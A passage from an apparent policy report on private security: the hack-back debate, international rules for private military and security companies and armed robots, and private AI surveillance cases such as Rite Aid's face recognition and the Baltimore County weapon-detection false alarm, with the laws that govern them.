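Another argument for hacking back is that attackers will continue until they face serious consequences. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, has described the aim of the administration's 2026 cyber strategy as "introducing costs and consequences" for adversaries. Opponents doubt that private operations would achieve this, since criminal groups have repeatedly recovered from coordinated police takedowns. A group that can replace dozens of servers after an international operation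 would suffer little from losing one to a victim. Hacking back might still be worthwhile during an attack, when even an hour's interruption could save data, but a company can usually get much of that benefit by disconnecting its own systems.

Supporters' best argument for lifting the ban is the skill of private security teams. In *Cyber offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang imagine an email company whose team has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw in the gang's tools that would let it send decryption keys to the victims. The company could help many people at once, but its employees might go to prison for trying. A ban with this result is hard to defend if the police have neither the time nor the knowledge to do the work themselves.

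Some of the most skilled companies do not want a general right to hack back. Drew Bagley, a vice president of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Bloomberg Government that disorganized hacking back would have many unintended consequences. He wanted companies to make active defense as widespread as possible instead. Bruce Byrd, general counsel of Palo Alto Networks, warned against "taking a sledgehammer to every intrusion" because defenders can learn from some of them. Both firms sell defensive products, so they have a commercial interest in this position, but they also know how much can go wrong. The 2017 bill would have given the same legal defense to skilled teams like theirs and to any other victim of a persistent intrusion, however incompetent.

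The argument revived in March 2026, when the administration's strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to disrupt adversary networks. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that this sounded like a call for hack-back, which he called "an incredibly dumb idea". Cooper and colleagues thought the strategy stopped short of authorizing private operations. They warned companies that an executive order could not suspend the 1986 act and that informal promises not to prosecute would not protect them. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Cairncross has said that the administration is not asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

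### Whose machine the response reaches

Schneier objects that a computer that looks like the source of an attack may not be the source, and that even if it is, someone else may be controlling it. The Justice Department's 2015 guidance was concerned with the second problem. Many intrusions come from compromised systems, so hacking back can damage another victim's computer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ Issues Best Practices For Data Breach Response* (2015) explained.

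Factual attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack, has improved considerably since the debate began, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. But better identification of machines does not solve the problem of hijacked ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a defensive system correctly identifies the attacking machine 98% of the time, and 70% of attacks pass through machines hijacked from bystanders. Assume also that the system is equally accurate whether or not the attack passes through a hijacked machine, and that every machine it wrongly identifies belongs to a bystander. If it sends 1,000 automatic responses, they are distributed as follows.

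| Machine that the response reaches | Number of responses |
|---|---|
| The attacker's own machine | 294 |
| A bystander's hijacked machine | 686 |
| An unrelated machine, named by mistake | 20 |

Of the system's 1,000 responses, 294 reach the attacker and 706 reach a bystander, even though its maker could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. Perfect accuracy would only reduce the number reaching bystanders to 700. At 98% accuracy, the system would reach attackers more often than bystanders only if fewer than about 49% of attacks came through hijacked machines.

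Checking who owns each machine before the system acts could help more. Suppose this second check blocked nine out of ten responses against bystanders and none against attackers. The system would then hit 294 attackers and about 71 bystanders, so nearly one response in five would still hit the wrong party.

Supporters of hacking back can reply that a hijacked machine is still part of the attack, and that its owner may even benefit if someone disables the malware. This argument is reasonable if the response only blocks traffic at the defender's end or reads a log with the owner's consent, but much less convincing if the response shuts down the machine. That machine may also run a hospital's appointment system, and the defender usually cannot tell from outside what else a shutdown would stop.

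The real proportions vary by type of attack. A system that responds to floods of traffic from thousands of hijacked home devices would do far worse than the one in the example, while one that responds to attacks from servers rented by a gang might do better. Even then, the servers belong to a hosting company, which may have other customers on the same hardware.

### The charge of vigilantism

Schneier would object to hacking back even if victims could always identify their attackers. He argues that counterattack is a normal tactic in war but is revenge in peacetime, because it punishes people whom no court has convicted. Someone accused of a crime has a right to a lawyer and a fair trial. He would reject letters of marque, the licenses that governments once gave to private warships, for the same reason.

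The objection is strong against a company that destroys a gang's servers after an attack to punish it, but weaker against one that interrupts an attack in progress, since stopping a robbery doesn't require a trial first. The sponsors of the 2017 bill tried to respect this distinction by limiting defenders mainly to gathering information and forbidding them to destroy other people's data.

Most victims, however, discover a theft after the data has gone. The nearest traditional right is then the owner's limited right to chase a thief and take back his goods, which generally requires him to act promptly. This right suits stolen data badly because data, unlike a painting, can be copied. A company that deletes its files from one server cannot know how many copies remain, so it would be entering someone else's computer for a benefit it could not verify.

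Supervision would address part of Schneier's objection, because someone other than the angry victim would decide whether to act. The White House took this approach in August 2026 with its program of federally approved private operations. A victim who acts alone is still subject to the 1986 act.

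## Rules for private military and security companies since the Iraq war

Governments also hire companies to use force for them, and during the Iraq war the United States did so on a scale its laws were not written for. Private military and security companies (PMSCs) sell armed guarding, military support and other security services. Most of the international rules on PMSCs were written after 2007, when American guards killed civilians in Baghdad and it was unclear which court could try the guards.

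### Nisour Square and the courts

On September 16, 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, which protected diplomats for the State Department, stopped their convoy in Nisour Square, a busy junction in Baghdad. Lubin recounts in *AI Broke the Code* that the guards opened fire and killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in what witnesses described as an unprovoked assault. One of the dead was the driver of a white Kia, which kept rolling toward the convoy after a bullet killed him. The guards' lawyers later argued that their clients had mistaken it for a car bomb.

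Iraq could not prosecute the guards because in 2004 the American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity from Iraqi law for anything they did under their contracts. American military courts were a doubtful alternative because the guards worked for diplomats rather than the armed forces. That left a federal statute on crimes committed abroad, which covered contractors of civilian agencies only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. The guards' lawyers argued that protecting diplomats did not support that mission.

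A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009 because prosecutors had used statements that the guards had to give investigators or lose their jobs. An appeals court revived it, and in 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. In 2017 the appeals court accepted that the statute applied, but it ordered a new trial for the guard convicted of murder and new sentences for the others. His retrial ended in 2018 with a deadlocked jury, but a third jury convicted him that December. President Trump pardoned all four men in December 2020. Victims and their families also brought civil suits.

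Iraq ended the contractors' immunity in 2009, but American criminal law still does not clearly cover every federal contractor abroad. Bills to extend it to all of them repeatedly failed in Congress, so prosecutors may still have to prove a contractor's link to the Defense Department.

### The Montreux Document

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun work on rules for these companies in 2006, and the killings made that work urgent. Seventeen states, including Afghanistan, China, Iraq and the United States, finalized the Montreux Document in September 2008, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)*. Nearly 60 states now support the document.

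The document is not a treaty and creates no new obligations. Its first part restates what international law already requires of states and companies in armed conflict, and its second part recommends more than 70 good practices. Both parts divide responsibility among three kinds of state:

- The contracting state hires the company. It keeps its own legal obligations when it does so, and it may not hand over tasks that the law of war reserves for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. It should check a company's record and training before hiring it.
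- The territorial state is the country where the company works. It should license companies and enforce its own law against them.
- The home state is the country where the company is registered or has its main management. It should consider requiring permission to sell such services abroad.

At Nisour Square, the United States was both the contracting state and the home state, and Iraq was the territorial state. These categories work less well when a company uses machines as guards. A firm registered in one country might protect a mine in a second, using armed robots that its staff supervise from a third and that run on software written in a fourth. The Montreux Document has good practices for the first two countries, but no separate role for the country where the supervisors work or the one where engineers decided what the robots would treat as a threat.

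The Montreux Document defines a private military and security company as a business that provides military or security services. A mining company that buys security robots and runs them itself would normally fall outside this definition.

### The International Code of Conduct and its association

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, published in November 2010, is addressed to companies rather than states. Its seventy provisions cover matters such as the use of force, detention, staff vetting and incident reporting. More than 700 companies signed it in the first three years, when signing involved no outside checks.

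The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), founded in Geneva in 2013, was meant to supply those checks. Companies, governments and civil society groups share control of its board. To be certified, a company has an independent auditor assess its management against a recognized industry standard, then gives the association further evidence about its human rights risks. The association monitors members through yearly self-assessments, public information and visits to their work sites.

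People who believe a member company has harmed them can complain to the association. The association examines whether the company's own complaints procedure is fair and accessible, recommends changes, and can help the two sides reach a settlement. It does not decide who was right or award compensation. If a company fails to cooperate or correct a breach, the board can suspend or expel it.

Expulsion mainly hurts companies whose customers require membership, as the US State Department has done for guards who protect its diplomats. Lubin points out that the association cannot issue binding decisions or compel anyone to produce evidence, and that participation by states and companies has fallen significantly. Only about 135 of the original signatories became founding members. In the early 2020s its government members were Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and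 the United States, so most countries where armed guards work in dangerous conditions had not joined.

### What the United States lets its contractors do

A 1998 US law defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Government-wide guidance from 2011 puts combat in this category, along with security work likely to turn into combat. A contractor may therefore guard the gate of a base but may not join an attack. Because the limit applies to the function, a contractor can't avoid it by using a machine to fight.

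The Defense Department's standard contract terms for work abroad let contractors use deadly force in self-defense. Security contractors may also use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to protect the people or property named in their contract. Like the law of self-defense, this test assumes that someone is judging whether there is danger.

These limits bind only companies that the US government hires. In 2025 Haiti's government engaged US contractors for a task force that deployed drones to kill gang members. According to Bernard, the drones may have killed up to 300 people between March and July 2025. He argues that it is hard to see these killings as anything but extrajudicial unless the violence in Haiti counts as an armed conflict. Contractors who do such work may need an American export license, but the policy on inherently governmental functions does not apply to them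 because they work for a foreign government.

The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

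The directive binds the department's own organizations and affects contractors only indirectly. A manufacturer that wants to sell the department an autonomous gun must build one that can pass the reviews, and a contractor that operates the gun will normally have to follow the department's instructions. The directive doesn't apply if the same manufacturer sells a similar gun to a private port. It also excludes cyber capabilities, even those the department owns.

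### A national law: Switzerland

Switzerland has turned part of the voluntary system into law. Since 2015, companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland have had to declare their plans to the foreign ministry and wait while officials decide whether to investigate. The ministry can forbid the work. The companies must also adhere to the International Code of Conduct.

The Swiss law bans direct participation in hostilities abroad, meaning taking part in the fighting of an armed conflict, and a violation carries up to three years in prison. Besides armed guarding, the law covers intelligence work and the operation of weapons systems. Because it applies to services provided "from Switzerland", it should also apply to an operator in Zurich who supervises an armed robot in another country. This closes one of the gaps in how the Montreux Document divides responsibility.

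Officials still assess the company, its customer and the planned service, but the law sets no technical standard for the machine and no limit on how much decision-making the company may leave to it. South Africa's law, which governs security work inside the country, has more detailed rules about people. Guards, installers of security equipment and those who monitor its signals must each register after checks on their training and criminal record, but a registered installer may fit a device that no official has tested for errors.

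### Three duties when a machine acts

These rules all rely on vetting people before they start work, training them, and disciplining them if they do wrong. If a company replaces ten guards with two robots and a supervisor, the rules apply to fewer people, even though the company may be using just as much force.

The Code requires a company's personnel to take all reasonable steps to avoid force, and to use no more than is strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. They may fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. A trained guard applies these rules in stages, typically shouting first, then showing a weapon, and firing only as a last resort.

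Someone has to turn the stages into settings for a machine, such as how close a car may come and how long a warning lasts. Such settings can fail. At Nisour Square, a machine that treated continued movement after a warning as hostile would have fired at the white Kia, whose driver was already dead. If the guards' account was honest, they made the same mistake, but a jury could examine what they had seen and reject their excuse. The Code requires companies to train staff on each type of weapon they carry, but it does not require them to test whether a weapon that chooses its own targets can tell a threat from an accident.

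The second duty is identification. Guards must be individually identifiable while they work, as far as safety allows, so that a victim can report a particular person. The company must also register its vehicles with the national authorities. A number painted on a robot meets the apparent purpose of the rule but helps a victim much less than a guard's identification does, because it identifies only the hardware. The decision to use force may have come from a software update the night before, a site manager's settings or a supervisor in another country. To give victims the same help, the company would have to keep a record connecting each robot's number with the software version, settings and person on duty at the time.

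A machine could make the Code's third duty, incident reporting, easier to fulfill. A company must investigate and write a report on any incident involving its personnel that includes the use of a weapon, any escalation of force, or an injury. The report must give the time, place, people involved and circumstances. A robot with cameras can record most of this more accurately than a frightened guard would remember it.

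It is hard to decide what counts as an incident. If a robot classifies a child as an armed intruder and a supervisor cancels the response before any weapon is used, the Code does not clearly require a report. This near miss matters more than a human guard's would, because every robot with the same software may make the same error. American rules for security contractors in combat zones have a similar weakness. They require a report when "personnel" discharge a weapon, which a contractor could read as excluding a weapon that fired autonomously, though a separate duty may apply if someone is hurt.

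Discipline is even harder to transfer from guards to machines. A company can dismiss a reckless guard, and vetting should keep him from getting the same job elsewhere. But removing a faulty robot from one site does little good if the manufacturer has sold a hundred more like it, and the Code does not require a company to warn the other owners.

### Adapting the Code to new technology

ICoCA has started to address these problems. Its strategic plan for 2024 to 2030 includes adding human rights standards on new technology to the Code. Bernard wrote a research report for the association with a first interpretation of how the existing Code applies to such technology, and participants at a workshop in March 2025 discussed whether to revise the Code. The association and the ICT4Peace foundation, which works on technology and conflict, have also published a toolkit to help security companies use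 technology responsibly. The toolkit is the most practical of these steps, but it is guidance, so a company that ignores it has not necessarily broken the Code.

Article 25 of the Code may cover more than its drafters expected. It obliges members to take reasonable steps to ensure that their goods and services are not used to violate human rights or the law of war. Selling an armed robot without testing it could breach that duty. Lubin objects that the article concentrates on how a company uses a product, although engineers make many of the decisive choices when they design it. He would extend the Code to design, development and training.

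Such a duty would help with all three of the problems above, because it could require tests, records and warnings before anyone was hurt. But like the rest of the Code, it would not bind manufacturers that never join the association. The association could instead forbid its members to buy from manufacturers that refuse to share test results, which would work only if the members were important enough customers.

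### The UN draft instrument

The UN Human Rights Council has sought stronger rules since 2017, when it set up a working group of states to draft an international framework on PMSCs. The group published a fifth draft in October 2025 and a revised version on March 27, 2026, which states discussed at the group's seventh session in Geneva from April 27 to 30. They have not decided whether the framework will be a treaty. The fifth draft gives "should" and "shall" as bracketed alternatives, and calls the countries that accept it either "States Parties" or "States Participants". The council renewed the group's mandate in 2023, and it ran until October 2026, according to the Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025).

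At the April session, some states worried that parts of the text conflicted with their existing obligations or domestic law, and others worried that it would burden companies that operate lawfully. DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) calls these concerns legitimate. DCAF, a Geneva center that advises on the governance of security forces, wants the instrument to let national courts try serious crimes that company staff commit abroad and to define when companies are criminally responsible. Such rules, if clear, could have spared the Nisour Square prosecutors years of argument about jurisdiction.

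The draft's definition covers a wide range of services, including guarding people and buildings, operating weapons systems, and intelligence work, according to Privacy International (2026), a group that campaigns against surveillance abuses. Cyberspace appears only at the end of the list, in a phrase about support to armed and security forces. A company that defends a bank's network with autonomous software isn't obviously providing that kind of support. The definition might still cover it, because the list is open-ended and protecting "objects" could include protecting computers, but a government that wanted to exempt such companies would have a reasonable argument.

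Weapons receive much more attention. *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, a Geneva Academy paper (Mosidze, 2025), analyzes Article 11 of the October draft. The article would require states to control how PMSCs buy, store, move and dispose of arms, and to refuse a transfer if there was an overriding risk that a company might use the arms to commit crimes under international law, abuse human rights or violate the law of war. States would also have to keep PMSCs from acquiring or using any weapon whose use international law prohibits. Mosidze reads "weapons" broadly enough to include Tasers and some lasers, which the main treaty on the arms trade leaves out.

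Mosidze's criticisms mostly concern loopholes. The article does not mention diversion, which is the delivery of weapons to unauthorized users or their unauthorized use by authorized ones. It also does not require anyone to keep records of the weapons that companies acquire, although the Arms Trade Treaty obliges states to keep export records for at least ten years. For autonomous weapons, sales records would be a minimum. Investigators would also need to know which software a weapon was running when it fired, and his proposed record-keeping duty would not necessarily cover this.

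The October draft also lists "cyber weapons" among prohibited weapons, but in brackets, because some delegations want to delete the list. Mosidze notes that no treaty or customary rule bans cyber weapons as such. The law of war prohibits a cyber tool if it qualifies as a weapon and is inherently indiscriminate, which might be true of a worm that spreads to every computer it can reach. If states kept the phrase and read it literally, it could stop governments from hiring companies for many disruptive cyber operations, including the kind the White House decided to authorize in August 2026. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a restriction.

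Privacy International found that the largest gap in the revised draft concerns surveillance. The draft has a detailed article on weapons but none on how companies acquire and use surveillance technology, and its licensing article mentions privacy only as a reason to keep some contract details confidential. The group proposes a parallel article that would require states to oversee companies' use of biometric systems and AI-based tools, and to ban tools whose foreseeable use violates human rights. It also wants companies to assess the effects on personal data before and during their operations.

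The proposal would do more for people filmed by a guard robot than for people injured by one. It comes from a privacy group and, understandably, treats AI mainly as a means of watching people and collecting data. It has no rule on how much of a decision to use force a company may delegate to AI. The draft's training provisions cover the use of lethal and non-lethal equipment but, like the Code's, apply only to people.

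### The autonomous-weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. After more than ten years of talks, a group of experts adopted a report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

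The convention's Review Conference in November did not start those negotiations. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most participating governments wanted new binding rules, but the United States preferred voluntary ones and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia opposed the word "negotiate" until the other delegations dropped it in the early hours of November 21. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterward whether it should be binding.

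In both accounts of the conference, the dispute was about the duties of states and the conduct of war, and company-owned weapons do not come up in either. The convention applies only to armed conflict, so a protocol on autonomous weapons with the same scope would not cover an armed robot at a warehouse in peacetime. It could still cover company crews in a war by adopting a rule from the convention's amended protocol on mines, which requires each party to prevent and punish violations by people under its jurisdiction, whether or not they are soldiers.

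The two sets of talks could also reinforce each other. Article 11 of the UN draft on PMSCs would forbid companies to use weapons prohibited by international law. If states ever banned a class of autonomous weapons, that article would extend the ban to security companies without further negotiation. For now it would add little, because no treaty bans a weapon simply for choosing its own targets.

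## Private surveillance: guard robots, cameras and automatic alarms

Most of the security machines that private companies buy are unarmed and leave the response to a guard, a shop assistant or the police. Rules on the use of force therefore apply mainly to the people who respond. The law on the machines themselves is mostly about privacy, even though a false alarm can lead to an innocent person being handcuffed.

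### From patrol robots to plate-reader networks

Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, began leasing guard robots to businesses around 2015. Its K5, a rounded machine about five feet tall, patrolled shopping centers and parking lots, filming and reading license plates. In 2016 a K5 knocked down a toddler at a shopping center in Palo Alto, and a year later another drove into a fountain in Washington. The police in Huntington Park, California, leased a K5 for a park. In 2019 a woman there pressed its emergency button to report a fight, but the button alerted Knightscope because nobody had yet connected it to the police.

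License plate readers came into use in the United States in the late 1990s. Chad Marlow, who campaigns against the cameras for the American Civil Liberties Union, told a Senate subcommittee that venture capital and AI explained their recent spread (*Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, 2026). He argued that for investors to make large profits, the companies had to collect and share far more data. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, sells to police departments, homeowners' associations and shops. Its software also records a car's make, color and features such as a roof rack, so users can search for a car without knowing its plate.

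Shops began using face recognition in the early 2010s, and schools and offices later bought software that scans ordinary camera footage for guns. In 2025 Flock started offering businesses a drone kept in a rooftop dock. A guard can launch it to follow a suspected shoplifter and send video to the police.

| System | What it decides alone | What it passes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Guard robot | Where to drive; whether a shape is a person or a vehicle | Whether to question or report the person |
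| License plate reader | What the plate says; whether it is on a list of wanted cars | Whether to stop the car; when to search old records |
| Face recognition | Whether a face is similar enough to one on a watch list | Whether the match is right; what to do about it |
| Weapon detection | Whether an object looks like a gun | Whether the gun is real; whether to call the police |
| Security drone | How to fly and avoid obstacles | When to launch; whom to follow |

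With all five, a person decides whether to stop or accuse somebody. But that person often depends on what the machine sends, which may leave out any reason to doubt the alarm.

### Face recognition at Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to find people it suspected of shoplifting or other offenses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023 and announced a settlement at the same time, so the allegations never went to trial.

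In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described Rite Aid's watch list of at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures were poor stills from store cameras or phone snapshots. The software compared every customer with the list. When it found a close enough match, it sent both pictures to employees' phones with an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. But the alerts generally left out the software's confidence score, and Rite Aid had never taught its staff how to compare faces.

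Some of the alerts were clearly wrong. Over five days, one entry on the list produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. Employees in the Bronx added another entry in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, almost all of them around Los Angeles. The software also matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realized the mistake. After another false match, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

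The overall error rate is unknown because Rite Aid did not measure it. The company never tested either supplier's software for accuracy, although the first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid later switched to software that let employees report a bad match, but they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

The harm was also uneven across neighborhoods. About 60% of the Rite Aid stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with roughly 20% of all Rite Aid stores. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

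The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, the company must also delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses a similar biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, answer their complaints in writing, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks.

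Rite Aid replied that it had used the technology in only a "small group of stores" and had stopped more than three years earlier, according to The Record. But a single entry had set off 900 alerts across more than 130 stores.

Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the ban itself now has little effect, and the legal theory behind it matters more. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices and did not need a law on face recognition. Any American shop that lets untrained staff act on untested matches therefore risks a similar case.

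### The snack bag in Baltimore County

A false alarm can do harm even when human reviewers assess it correctly. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a private company's software that searches camera images for guns. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that the county pays $2.6 million for it, and that the city of Baltimore's schools have a $5.5 million deal with another supplier, Evolv. Baltimore County's schools are a public operator, but private companies buy the same kind of software.

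On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that by 7:06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety official working with the county police had reviewed and canceled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

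Allen told Griffin (2025), a local reporter, that several officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the Doritos bag.

The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which could cause someone to overlook the later message, The Baltimore Banner reported. The alert went to fifteen people. Under the district's procedure, only its safety office was meant to call for the police, and the other recipients were alerted for information. But someone who sees a picture of a possible gunman is likely to call for the police anyway.

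The district retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025 and reminded school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt these recommendations. These changes should make a canceled alert easier to notice but would not improve the software's ability to recognize guns.

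According to the inspector general, the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Omnilert admitted a false positive but said the system had "functioned as intended" by passing the image to people quickly, according to *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun*. Weeks later, another alert led police to search Parkville High School, where they found no threat.

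The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. This reasoning is incomplete because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with dark skin, for example because a hand and an object are harder to distinguish in poor light. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show whether the software is biased. Allen's grandfather separately asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white.

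### Why most alarms are false

Error rates are a problem for machines that only raise alarms, as they are for armed ones. Suppose that one million people visit a shopping center in a year, that five of them are armed, and that weapon-detection software raises an alarm for 0.1% of the other 999,995, or about 1,000 people. Even if the software detects all five armed visitors, only about one alarm in 200 is correct.

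Guards at this shopping center would see nearly three false alarms a day and a true one about every ten weeks. Dismissing some 200 false alarms between true ones would train them not to look carefully. Better software would help, but even with a tenth as many false alarms, about 95% of all alarms would still be false.

A separate reviewer can help more. If the reviewer rejects 99% of the 1,000 false alarms and never rejects a true one, the police receive 15 calls in the year. Five are justified, but the other ten would still send armed officers to an innocent person.

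Baltimore County's experience broadly fits the example. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general's report. The other alerts were not necessarily all false alarms, since the software may have correctly detected some guns that posed no danger, such as a police officer's.

### Evidence that the systems work

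Suppliers say their systems deter crime, help to catch offenders and reduce the cost of guards. The evidence is strongest for ordinary cameras. In 2019 Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, compared with places without them. The effect was clearest in parking lots.

The best evidence on face recognition comes from New Zealand, where a supermarket group tested it in 25 stores in 2024. An independent evaluation estimated that it reduced serious harmful behavior, such as assaults, by 16%. The supermarkets avoided several of Rite Aid's mistakes by limiting their watch list to serious incidents, deleting almost all other faces within a minute and having two trained employees check each match. Employees still confronted some customers by mistake, but the country's privacy commissioner found that the trial had complied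 with the law.

Flock has claimed that its plate readers help solve about a tenth of reported crimes in the United States, but its own employees wrote the study behind that figure. Plate readers can help police find a known car, but it is much harder to establish how many of the crimes in Flock's figure police would have solved anyway.

The evidence for weapon detection is weaker. A Baltimore County councilman said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but he gave no details publicly. In January 2025 Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun of a student who killed a classmate at a Nashville high school, because he was too far from the cameras. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its walk-through scanners found weapons. Most of the evidence on guard robots consists of accounts from manufacturers and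 their customers.

### Guard licensing and American privacy law

Guard licensing laws have little effect on these machines because legislators wrote them for people. California requires guards to pass a criminal background check and complete 40 hours of training. It defines a patrol company as a business that supplies a guard or another person, so a company that leases out only robots may not need a license. In Britain, contractors who monitor cameras covering public places generally need a license, but the software that selects what they should look at does not.

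State privacy laws restrict some of the machines more directly. Illinois has the strictest biometric law, passed in 2008, which requires companies to inform people in writing and get a written release before scanning their faces. A shop can't collect releases from everyone who walks in, so the law effectively rules out checking shoppers' faces against watch lists. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, although a 2024 amendment stopped them from claiming these sums again for every scan.

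Texas requires notice and consent for collecting biometric data, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. Washington State's 2017 biometric law exempts security purposes. New York City requires shops that collect biometric data to post a sign at the entrance. Portland, Oregon, bans private face recognition in places open to the public. A national chain may therefore have to run the same cameras under different rules in different stores.

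Most state laws on license plate readers concern the police. New Hampshire police, for example, must delete a plate record within three minutes unless the plate matches one on their lists. California also regulates private operators, which must secure their data and publish a privacy policy. People harmed by a violation can sue. Under most of these laws, a shop that photographs every car in its parking lot has far fewer duties than a police department using the same camera.

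### European data protection

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to any of these systems that record identifiable people. A company can usually justify ordinary cameras by its legitimate interest in security if it informs people, films no more than it needs and deletes the footage promptly.

Face recognition is much harder to justify. The GDPR forbids companies to identify people from biometric data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using face recognition to find people whom courts had banned from its stores. The cameras had scanned every customer, including children.

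British regulators have been more permissive. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its law has an exception for preventing crime. In 2023 the regulator allowed Facewatch, which runs a watch list for many shops, to keep operating after the company agreed to focus on repeat offenders and serious offenses.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the systems as well as the data. It classifies remote biometric identification systems as high-risk. These systems identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this classification to private property too, and give the example of identifying a suspected burglar from a camera there. Rite Aid's system would have been classified as high-risk under the Act.

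According to the draft, a face scanner that checks for banned fans at a stadium entrance would not fall under the high-risk rules, because visitors step in front of it to get in. A shop might then avoid those rules by making every customer face a scanner at the door, even though this would give customers no more real choice.

The draft also excludes plate readers and weapon detection from this category if they use no biometric data. The biometric rules would therefore not cover software like Omnilert's, even though its false alarms can bring armed police.

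Some of the act's duties already apply to private companies:

- Since February 2025, companies may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or camera footage. They also may not use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Companies must help their staff to understand the AI systems they use. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
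- Transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. For example, the supplier of a guard robot that talks to people must make sure they know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

The act also bans live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, with a few exceptions. This ban covers the police and companies acting on their behalf, but not a shop looking for customers it has barred.

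The rules for high-risk biometric systems were due in August 2026 but now start on December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The postponed rules include requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Under one of them, a company generally may not act on a remote identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, which would have changed the procedure at Rite Aid.

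The amendment clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A private company can generally keep using such a system without following the new rules until the system's design changes significantly, so shops have some reason to buy before the rules start.

Few private security companies will benefit from the military and national-security exclusion in the EU's AI Act. Article 2 exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity uses them. A contractor that runs cameras only for an army base could qualify, but if it uses the same software to guard a warehouse, the act applies to that work. A power company protecting its own plant would also struggle to show an exclusively national-security purpose, even if the government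 considers the plant vital.

The AI Act's exclusion for national security does not cover public security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the two are difficult to distinguish. Data protection law also limits the exclusion's value. The article explains that the comparable exemption for personal data covers only purely governmental activity, so it does not extend to data that a private company first collected.

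### How private records reach the police

A company can give its recordings to the police voluntarily, let them search its system, sell them the data, or hand it over under a subpoena or warrant. Flock's private customers, for instance, can share their cameras with a local police department, which lets the police see parking lots and private streets where they have no cameras of their own.

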